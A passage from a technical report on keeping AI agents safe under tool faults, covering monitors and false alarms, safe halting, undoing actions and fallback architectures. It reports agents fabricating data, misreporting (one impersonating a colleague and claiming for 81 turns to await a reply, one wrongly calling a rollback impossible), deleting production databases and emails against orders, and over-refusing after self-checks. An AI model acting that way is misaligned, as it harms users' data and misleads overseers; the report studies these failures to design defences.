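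A monitor that checked answers against the tool outputs did better. It used code to verify figures and recompute totals, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check for other mistakes. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor started supervising individual steps only after an error appeared, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Recomputing the total also didn't help when the agent had correctly added up incomplete rows.

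Prompts had a similar limit. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but fabrication rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) reports more success with a prompt that prescribed a response for each status the database could return. Across six small open models on one set of booking dialogues, the share of turns with invented results fell from 39.7% to 14.2% after a server error, and from 47.8% to 20.8% when the database returned results from the wrong domain, such as restaurants instead of hotels. This kind of prompt needs a status field that records the failure, which a silent fault does not provide.

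The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Removing the step in which agents write out their reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% in the same models. Kraishan, however, compared models with different training or settings and found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts, although they changed their next action more often. Some written reasoning probably helps an agent question its data, but a model sold as a reasoning model isn't necessarily better at detecting faults.

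### Temporary or permanent?

An agent that notices an error still has to choose a response. Retrying a call may work if the server is briefly busy, but not if the agent lacks permission. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with a mix of faults taken from bug reports on 1,774 software projects. About 91% of the faults were permanent. Task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

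In the reasoning traces examined, agents did not distinguish permanent errors from temporary ones. Typically, an agent guessed that it had used the wrong format, changed a parameter and tried again, up to 12 times in a row. These were selected traces, so they do not establish how often agents make this mistake. Overall, agents switched to another tool more often than they retried the same one (after 57% of failed calls, compared with 21%). Switching would be sensible if only one tool had failed, but in this experiment a permanent fault affected every tool.

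Agents can also make the opposite mistake and fail to repeat a call when they should. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first experiment, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases when a temporary error appeared in the tool's response, where such errors usually appear. When the error appeared in a separate note instead, those five responded correctly almost every time.

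The same change could also make a model's behaviour worse. With the error in its usual place, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. When the software deleted the failed call from the conversation and edited an earlier message to include a note with advice to stop, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. It stopped in 100% of cases when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message. A developer who tests only whether an agent recovers from temporary errors could therefore choose a way of reporting errors that keeps the agent from stopping when it should.

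Woo and colleagues then built the safer form into the software that runs the model. Success on ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but there was no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. In a small trial where a data service refused a coding agent access, the agent reported honestly in all 12 runs with the note, but wrote a file of invented results in 5 of the 12 runs without it.

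The software still has to classify the error correctly. On ToolMaze, it gave the right advice for 29.8% of explicit errors, no advice for 66.3% and the wrong advice for 3.9%. Wrong advice can do more damage than no advice, because a model told that a permanent fault is temporary will keep trying, and retrying a payment may send it twice.

### Stronger models and enforced checks

Most of the models above are small or no longer new. The strongest in these experiments are GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which Dip and colleagues tested on counting tasks with silent faults. They gave wrong counts in 89.4%, 62.3% and 59.0% of runs, compared with an average of 74.0% for seven open models. The tool returned only a number, so even a very capable model could not detect the fault without further queries. None of these studies includes the newer models released since.

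The GPT-5.6 models could use the evidence when told to run the count check themselves. Their wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but their correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they had begun to refuse almost everything.

Warning the model and letting it decide was also unreliable. On the open models, a judge with access to the extra counts flagged 82.4% of runs with faults, but the agents still reported the number in 77.4% of flagged runs. When the check warned the agents directly, 70.1% of answers were wrong. Also allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the surrounding software withheld the number instead, only 1.7% of answers were wrong, and accuracy on fault-free tasks did not change. For the GPT-5.6 models, at most 1.4% of answers were wrong.

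Withholding a number mostly replaces a wrong answer with no answer, but correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for an agent about to make a payment, but it may not be for one answering a casual question.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of an agent's steps fall outside its validated conditions, and that a monitor catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of normal steps. In 10,000 steps there are 100 exits, of which it catches 90. The other 9,900 steps produce 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

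90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

Normal steps are so much more common than exits that the detector raises more false alarms than correct ones, despite its small error rate on normal steps and high success rate on exits. The same calculation for two monitors described above, again assuming that 1% of cases are exits, shows how much the false-alarm rate matters.

| Monitor | Exits caught | Normal cases flagged | Alarms that are right |
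|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Rules learned from fault-free runs (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | 79.6% | 1.39% | 37% |
| A judge that sees extra counts (Dip and colleagues) | 82.4% | 13.9% | 6% |

The comparison is rough because the judge's rates apply to whole runs, while the others apply to single steps or results. Still, the learned rules' alarms are far more trustworthy than the example monitor's, though the rules catch fewer faults.

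False alarms are likely over long runs. If alarms on normal steps are independent and each step has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. At the 1.39% rate, the chance is still about 50%. An owner who has to respond every time will soon stop reading the alarms.

Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their errors were independent. With two copies of the example monitor, 77% of alarms would then be right, but the pair would catch 81% of exits instead of 90%. In practice, monitors often make the same errors. Dip and colleagues found that when a learned rule wrongly rejected a result, it tended to reject it again on a second try.

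### The Intervention Paradox

The damage a false alarm does depends on the response to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that the response is often harmful. They trained a critic, a small model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

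On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several pieces of information, the success rates were as follows.

| Agent's model | No critic | Undo and retry | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |

Rolling back actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by 26 percentage points but did not change GLM-4.7's. Nearly all of the drop came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After one rollback, it often abandoned that answer, started an unnecessary search, triggered more interventions and ran out of steps.

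Whether intervention pays depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot of 50 tasks on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At these rates, intervention should help only if an agent fails more than d / (r + d) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 82% of the time. Qwen-3-8B was above that threshold, and in the full test the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. With the same r and d, intervention would lower the success rate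 of an agent that fails 40% of the time by about 29 points.

The inequality is true by definition, so the experiments support it only by showing how large d can be. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts. This is only partly right, because d includes the critic's false alarms and would be 0 if the critic never interrupted a successful run. Their estimate for a perfect critic suggests that both accuracy and the agent's reaction matter. Perfect accuracy removed the losses, but the gains were only 4.0 to 7.7 points because agents often failed again after a justified correction.

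Changing the alarm threshold did not fix the method either. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the best of six settings still scored 3 points lower than using no critic. The experiments used three agents and two crude interventions, so better-designed corrections may do less harm. The researchers recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment, which is sensible, but a pilot of that size gives imprecise estimates for rare outcomes. At the success rate in the ALFWorld pilot, 50 tasks include only about five that the agent would have completed, and the estimate of d depends entirely on those five.

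### Where to set the threshold

Success rates treat every failed task as equally bad, but a missed exit that sends money to the wrong supplier costs far more than a needless pause. Let M be the cost of a missed exit, N the cost of a needless stop, and q the probability that the agent is outside its conditions, given the alarm. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is the better choice when

q · M > (1 − q) · N, or q > N / (M + N).

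Suppose a needless stop costs the invoice agent's owner €20 in staff time, while a missed exit costs €2,000 on average. The threshold is 20 / 2,020, or about 1%, and 15% of the alarms are correct, so the agent should stop at each one. For an agent that renames files, a missed exit might cost only €10 to fix. The threshold is then 20 / 30, or 67%, so the same alarm does not justify a stop. This monitor raises 495 false alarms for every 90 correct ones, so stopping at every alarm saves money only if a missed exit costs more than 5.5 times as much as a needless stop.

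The monitor's sensitivity is also a choice. The next table compares three invented settings over 10,000 steps with 100 exits from the validated conditions. It measures losses in units of one needless stop and leaves out losses from justified stops.

| Setting | Exits caught | Normal steps flagged | Total cost if M = 10 | Total cost if M = 100 | Total cost if M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 450 | 4,050 | 40,050 |
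| Middle | 90% | 5% | 595 | 1,495 | 10,495 |
| Sensitive | 98% | 15% | 1,505 | 1,685 | 3,485 |

Each setting works best in one column, so a single threshold for everything an agent does will be wrong for some of its actions. It makes sense to use a sensitive setting before payments and a strict one before searches.

If stopping sometimes fails to prevent the loss, the rates r and d come back in. Weighting the condition of Vasudev and colleagues by cost gives

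p > d · N / (r · M + d · N).

With the ALFWorld values and M = 20N, the threshold falls from 82% to about 19%. An intervention that lowers the success rate can therefore still be worthwhile if preventing a failure matters much more than preserving a success.

Dip and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no cost estimates. Their software withholds a result if the check that failed has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and otherwise only warns the agent. They estimate this rate as 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of fault-free examples on which the check held, so a learned check needs at least 98 examples before it can withhold a result. No learned check reached that number in their experiments, so only the exact checks withheld results. The rule keeps unreliable checks from blocking results, but it treats a payment and a search alike and ignores how often agents leave their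 validated conditions.

That frequency is usually the hardest number to obtain, and it changes. Panthi and Abdelfattah advise operators to measure how common faults are and how often the monitor flags correct results before relying on it. If a faulty software update raises the share of steps outside the conditions from 1% to 20%, the example monitor's alarms are right 82% of the time instead of 15%. An operator who knows the bank changed its interface overnight therefore has good reason to act on alarms that would not have justified stopping the agent the day before.

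## When is it safe to stop, and what must be undone?

An operator who decides to stop an agent after an alarm must still choose how to stop it. Switching the agent off prevents further actions but does not undo the changes it has already made. A stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, and a software agent stopped partway through a purchase can leave a customer charged for goods that nobody has ordered.

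### What a halted agent leaves behind

Many tasks consist of steps that make sense only together. If an agent moves customer records between two databases by copying and then deleting them, stopping partway leaves some customers in both. Software also often locks a record while changing it so that no other program can alter it. If an agent stops while holding the lock, other programs may be unable to change the record until the lock expires or someone releases it.

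An unanswered request is harder to deal with. If the agent halts after sending a payment but before the bank replies, no one can tell from its own records whether the money has moved. Halting can also leave ongoing duties undone. If an agent that forwards urgent complaints halts, it stops forwarding them, and no error appears because the only failure is that an expected message never arrives.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, points out that a stored credential can still give access long after its owner meant it to lapse. Agents can also leave behind partly completed purchases and deletion requests that have reached only some of the copies. The survey found that research has concentrated on how agents accumulate and retrieve such information, and less on how to recover from errors in it or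 give it up.

A halted run can look harmless but leave behind changes that need to be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no work done and the account still under the wrong name.

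### Four tests for a resting state

Four tests help to establish whether a halted software agent is in a safe state:

- *No action has an unknown outcome.* Every request that could have changed something has either taken effect or failed, and the agent's software has established which.
- *The records are consistent.* They agree with one another and with the outside world, and no lock or half-finished change remains.
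- *No authority is still live.* The agent's passwords, access tokens and scheduled jobs no longer work, unless another component needs them for the clean-up.
- *Somebody is informed.* A responsible person knows that the agent has stopped, what remains undone and which duties now need another owner.

The run in the simulated company fails the second test because the staff directory contains a false name. It also fails the fourth because the agent reported only that it was waiting. A monitor that checked only whether the process had ended would have missed both failures.

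An agent can pass all four tests after doing serious damage. If it has published a false statement about a competitor, the records may be consistent and everyone may know about it. Establishing that the agent has come to rest therefore doesn't establish what somebody must undo.

### Which actions can be undone?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes according to their effect on the outside world.

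| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | changes nothing | read a file, query a database | none |
| Reversible | an exact inverse exists | create a file, set a flag | usually small |
| Compensable | no exact inverse, but another action leads to an acceptable state | send an email (then a correction), book a ticket (then cancel for a fee) | always above zero |
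| Irreversible | no compensation exists, or it costs too much | settle a payment, delete unique data without a backup | no full remedy |

Calling the first class "idempotent" is misleading, and "read-only" would be more accurate. Engineers normally call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, even if it changes something the first time, as when an agent sets a flag to "paid".

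The *reversibility ratio* of a task T is the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible:

ρ(T) = (read-only tools + reversible tools) / all tools.

Suppose the invoice agent has five tools, which let it read an invoice, look up a purchase order, ask the bank for a payment's status, place or lift a hold on an invoice, and pay. Only paying is irreversible, so the share of reversible tools is ρ = 4/5 = 0.8. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions will on average include at least (1 − ρ) · n actions that cause an unavoidable loss if the user's requirements change. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending email has a ratio of 0.5, yet it may read 100 files and send one email. The ratio also gives a €5,000 payment the same weight as a misdirected calendar invitation. It is useful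 for comparing sets of tools, but it is a poor guide to how difficult or expensive a run will be to undo.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the tool as much as on the action. In April 2026 an agent deleted a production database that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, hosted on Railway, Tom's Hardware reported. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent called the API directly, where deletion took effect immediately and had no undo, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API, which made deletion reversible without any improvement in the agent. Zhai and colleagues argue more generally that a better model cannot reverse a settled payment, but a better tool can make the next mistake less harmful.

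They also propose a rule for how far back to go. The agent returns to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and keeps all earlier work. They tested the rule on tasks in which users changed their minds partway through, with simulated tools and 1,008 runs of DeepSeek-V3. A judge scored the results 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the rule, the agent took 0.78 undoing actions per run instead of 3.44. The rule saved little computing, since total steps fell only from 30.2 to 27.6 and the amount of text processed rose. For a fallback, reducing the number of undoing actions matters more than saving computing, because each one is another change that can go wrong.

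### What each recovery mechanism can restore

Databases group related changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole agent task. The changes become final only if the required conditions hold; otherwise the system rolls them back or compensates for them. A database can guarantee an all-or-nothing result because it controls all its data. An agent also changes things in banks, mailboxes and other people's systems, so its designers have to combine several partial mechanisms.

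| Mechanism | What it does | What it restores | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | saves a copy of the agent's state | the agent's conversation, its files or its whole machine, depending on the design | anything outside the saved area, such as sent messages |
| Staged action | holds an action until checks have passed | nothing needs restoring, since nothing has happened yet | an action already released |
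| Compensating action | offsets an earlier action with a new one | an acceptable state, not the original one | effects without a counterpart |
| Idempotency key | labels a request so that a repeat has no second effect | nothing: it prevents duplicates | a first request that was wrong |

Staging is the strongest of these when the task allows it. In *Cordon* (2026), a transaction can become final only if it complies with the user's current intent and the agent's authority, its outside effects are still on hold, and the local changes are recoverable. The system then records which effects are committed, aborted, pending or compensated, which is the information needed for the first test. But an agent cannot stage a step if it needs the result, such as a reservation number, to continue.

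A related mistake is to treat a tool's reply as proof that an action's effects are final. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Atomix* that common agent software does this, so faults or competing agents can leave behind partial effects and outdated writes. Their system releases an irreversible action only once no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

An older model for compensation is the *saga*, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent creates a customer account and then places an order under it, it must cancel the order before it closes the account. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when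 it builds the workflow, while STRATUS records what the agent has done and gives the list to an undo agent. *POLAR* objects that neither lets anyone inspect the recovery path before the agent acts. The objection is a good one, because if a supplier charges for cancellations, people need to know before the agent places the order.

An idempotency key works only if every retry uses the same key. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model writes its request again each time, so a key calculated from the text may change. "Invoice 4417" and "Inv. 4417" would produce different keys, and the bank would treat the two requests as separate payments. It is safer to have ordinary code assign the key once, when the agent first decides to pay, and store it with the invoice.

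### A timeout at payment 83 of 200

Suppose the bank has confirmed 82 of the invoice agent's payments. The agent sends payment 83, for €3,000, and receives no reply within five seconds. A prompt reply is one of its validated conditions, so it must fall back. Either the request never arrived, or the bank paid and its reply was lost. Let p be the probability that the bank paid, and f the probability that the bank's status service does not yet show a payment the bank has made. The table uses invented values of p = 0.5 and f = 0.05, and assumes that any retry goes through.

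| Response | If the bank had paid | If it had not | Expected overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | the ledger wrongly lists the invoice as unpaid | the supplier waits for the money | none yet |
| Retry blindly | the supplier receives €6,000 | the supplier receives €3,000 | p · €3,000 = €1,500 |
| Check, then retry only if unpaid | the agent usually finds and records the payment | the supplier receives €3,000 | p · f · €3,000 = €75 |

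The immediate halt only postpones the problem, although it looks best in the last column. An employee who later pays everything the ledger lists as open will make the same mistake as the blind retry, with the same expected cost of €1,500.

Waiting before the check reduces f, since a payment may take a while to appear. A key that the bank honours removes most of the remaining risk, because a mistaken retry then does not make a second payment. If the bank cannot confirm whether the payment went through, the agent should not retry. It should mark the payment as pending and give a person the reference number, so that nobody assumes the payment failed.

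The other 117 invoices are simpler because they are separate debts, so it is acceptable to stop with 83 payments made and 117 open. The software releases its lock on the batch, withdraws the agent's access to the bank, and tells the approver which invoices remain and when the first is due. Stopping halfway through a transfer between two company accounts would not be acceptable, because the money would be in neither account.

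### Does checking before a retry work?

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in a simulator. After an unclear result, the software waits and then checks whether the intended change has happened. It reports success if the change has happened, and repeats the request once with the same key if it has not. If the check is inconclusive, it checks again.

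The agents, all running Gemini Flash-Lite, had two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message; the other was to record an invoice. The researchers injected four kinds of fault: timeouts after the request had gone out, delayed updates, partial changes and conflicts with other users. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%. Each figure below comes from 25 of the 300 runs.

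| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates: blind retry | Runs with duplicates: check first | Success: blind retry | Success: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

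Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant. Success rates alone can be misleading. In the invoice task at the highest fault level, blind retries reached the right final state in 96% of runs but duplicated something in 76%.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A more careful agent might have done better. The remaining 20% is also imprecise, since five runs out of 25 are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 39%. Still, 20% is too high for payments, even at fault rates far above those of an ordinary bank.

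In a separate experiment on the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%. Checking and then retrying succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, while retrying blindly succeeded in 58% and produced duplicates in 42%. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the check, and that a retry adds another chance for faults. This supports a cautious default fallback in which the agent finds out what happened and leaves any retry to a person unless the action is safe to repeat.

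The check must also distinguish success from failure. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, did not notice that the command had failed, and tried to move a user's files there one by one, which destroyed them. It then looked at the old folder, found it empty and concluded that the move had worked. The old folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed, so the agent needed to look for them at their destination.

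Checks take time, so it makes sense to focus them on steps that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs on customer-service benchmarks. Each additional error in a state-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks, while errors in read-only steps had little or no effect. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% success rate to about 24%.

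### When a restored checkpoint is unsafe

Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent to a point where everything was in order, but it does not restore the rest of the world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five agent frameworks whose checkpoints save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own record of the task, Hermes and Cline save mainly the project files, and E2B saves the files and memory of a whole virtual machine. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each framework, 1,735 runs in all, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and looked for five kinds of failure.

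| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | the note "validated" returns, but the file comes back in an older, unvalidated version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | the conversation dates from after a repair and its tests, the files from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | a restored mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
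| The second attempt takes a different course | a random selection of tests misses the defect that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an effect it has already caused | it requests a second access credential, and nobody tracks the first | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if it involved something that could make the task fail or change its outcome, whether or not harm followed, so these shares do not measure damage. The last figure is low mainly because few of the benchmark tasks did anything lasting through an outside service. For an agent that makes payments, the last kind of failure would be the main concern. The first two kinds never occurred with E2B, which saves files and memory together, but a snapshot of a machine cannot include the bank's records.

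Suppose the invoice agent's software saves its state after every 50 payments, and somebody responds to the timeout by restoring the last save. The agent then has no record of payments 51 to 83. If it continues without stable keys, it will repeat 32 confirmed payments and perhaps payment 83, whose outcome is uncertain. With a limit of €5,000 per payment, the 32 duplicates could total €160,000, whereas blindly retrying payment 83 could have cost at most €3,000.

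Saving more often narrows the gap between acting and saving but cannot close it. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows with a lasting outside effect, such as a payment or a message, and forced a failure between the action and the save. When the agent acted first, recovery repeated an action in 90 cases. When it saved first, recovery skipped an action that had never happened in 93. Because the failures were forced, these results do not indicate how often such errors happen in practice, but they show that changing the order only replaces one error with the other.

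A better design writes two records. Before the payment, the software records that it is about to send payment 83 with a certain key, and afterwards it records the result. If it finds the first record without the second, the outcome is uncertain and it must check with the bank. Vanlightly recommends the same technique and uses the database term for it, *journaling*. The journal must be stored outside the checkpoint, because restoring the checkpoint would otherwise erase the entries the software needs.

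The agent's memory needs similar care. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let an agent keep lessons from an abandoned attempt, but treat observations that depended on undone actions as history to verify again. The meaning of a saved instruction can also change over time. An instruction to pay everything "currently due" can cover different invoices on Thursday than on Monday. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in their runs whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now".

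Restoring an earlier state also doesn't correct bad judgement. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

A system must choose which checkpoint to restore, because the latest may be the wrong one. Zhang and Liu (2026) give an example in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* of a document with an approved version and a newer one that failed a check. A system that restores the latest save picks the wrong version, and if the agent later repairs it, the mistake won't be visible in the finished document. Even with the approved version restored, it may be unsafe to continue if a retry could duplicate a change made outside the system. The correct result is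 then to halt or ask a person. Zhang and Liu add that an evaluation must also include cases where the system should continue, because otherwise a system that always halts would pass.

### How an agent deleted a course platform

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course site, while cleaning up after an interrupted run. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, described the incident on alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a second website with Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description, and it keeps a *state file* that lists the resources it manages. The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's setup to save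 perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev began at about 10 p.m. on 26 February, using a new computer. He had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those.

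Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. Then it said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it proceed. By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the database, the network and the load balancers, along with two and a half years of students' work and all the automatic backups he could see.

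Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only created duplicates, and the data was lost in the clean-up.

Several of the measures above would have helped. When Grigorev cancelled the run, the system failed the second test for a resting state because the state file and the cloud account did not match. A journal of what the interrupted run had created would have given the agent an exact list to delete. Without one, the agent had to work out which resources were new, and it then switched from a narrow compensation to a much broader one.

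The replacement of the state file resembles the second failure in the checkpoint study. The plan to destroy everything Terraform managed was reasonable while the file listed only duplicates, but became disastrous once the file listed production. The plan and the file were each sound in their own context, but they no longer matched. Checking Terraform's list of resources to be removed immediately before running the command would have caught the mismatch, because the list would have included the production database. Grigorev now reviews every destructive plan and runs the commands himself.

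A delayed deletion would have made the mistake easy to reverse, and Railway later introduced such a delay for its customers. An idempotency key would have made no difference, since the command ran only once, and no compensating action could have recreated the students' work. The remaining protection was a backup that the agent's commands could not delete, and Grigorev had one only by luck. He has since set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night a program restores a copy of the database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works.

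An agent's statement about what is recoverable does not replace such a test. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. The user told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the deletion.

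### Verify, finish or compensate, then stop

This evidence supports a particular order for a fallback that ends in a stop. Once the fallback begins, the agent starts no new work. Its software first verifies the outcome of every open request, then finishes or compensates for anything it cannot leave half done. It waits until this is complete before it releases locks, withdraws the agent's remaining access, informs a responsible person and ends the run.

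Whether an agent should finish a task or compensate for the steps it has already taken depends on how far the remaining step lies outside the validated conditions. Suppose an agent has charged a customer but not yet placed the order. A refund would cost €12 in fees and lost profit, and a wrong order would cost €200 (both figures are invented). Finishing is then cheaper on average if the chance of a wrong order is below 12 / 200, or 6%. If the shop's interface has just begun to return strange results, nobody can assume the chance is that low, so the refund is the better choice. If it is unclear whether the payment went through, the agent can neither place the order nor issue a refund until somebody has checked.

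Verification has to wait when harm is accumulating faster than anyone can check. When the agent was deleting emails from Summer Yue's inbox against her orders, cutting off its ability to delete should have come first. Ideally the software removes permission to make changes but leaves permission to read, so that verification can follow at once. This may leave a step half-finished, but that is usually a smaller problem than hundreds of further deletions.

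The agent is often the wrong component to do the cleanup. Vanlightly argues that the errors that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. Railway similarly observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. When the steps are known in advance, such as releasing a lock or querying a payment by its key, ordinary code can perform them without the model. An unforeseen repair, such as separating duplicate servers from real ones, needs a person to see the exact list of changes before anything runs.

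## How can an agent keep working with less authority?

Many alarms are false and some tasks cannot wait for a person, so a full stop is often more than the situation requires. The agent can instead switch to a degraded mode, in which it keeps working under limits such as those in an autonomy envelope. The operator has to set those limits and also know how late the agent can safely switch. Control engineers worked out how to determine this for physical machines in the 1990s.

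### The Simplex architecture

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a design that was then about 20 years old. A capable *advanced controller*, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A *decision module* switches to a simpler *baseline controller*, which engineers have certified in advance, before the advanced one can take the machine out of its safe region. The machine stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs, so the design suits controllers that use machine learning. The baseline controller can be as simple as a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, which Auto GCAS uses to keep aircraft from flying into the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

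The switch has to happen while the baseline controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines two sets of states. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. An admissible state is also *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the system within the recoverable set from then on.

Suppose a car travels towards a barrier at its maximum speed of 20 m/s, and its baseline controller brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 · 4) = 50 m to stop. At 30 m from the barrier, the car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. If the decision module checks the car every half second, the car can travel another 10 m between checks, so the module must switch to the baseline controller at 60 m. Engineers commonly add such a margin, based on how fast the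 state can change and the length of each time step.

The guarantee also holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design covers only faults in the advanced controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes either of the other two parts leaves the machine unprotected. Similarly, a monitor that runs on the agent's computer and uses the agent's password may fail when the agent does.

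### What an agent must keep in reserve

In an AI agent, the language model takes the place of the advanced controller, and a fallback written in ordinary code can take the place of the baseline controller. The agent is in a recoverable state only if it has enough time, budget and access left to complete that fallback:

t(left) ≥ t(fallback), b(left) ≥ b(fallback), and Π(fallback) ⊆ Π(left),

where t is time, b is money or another limited resource, and Π is a set of permissions.

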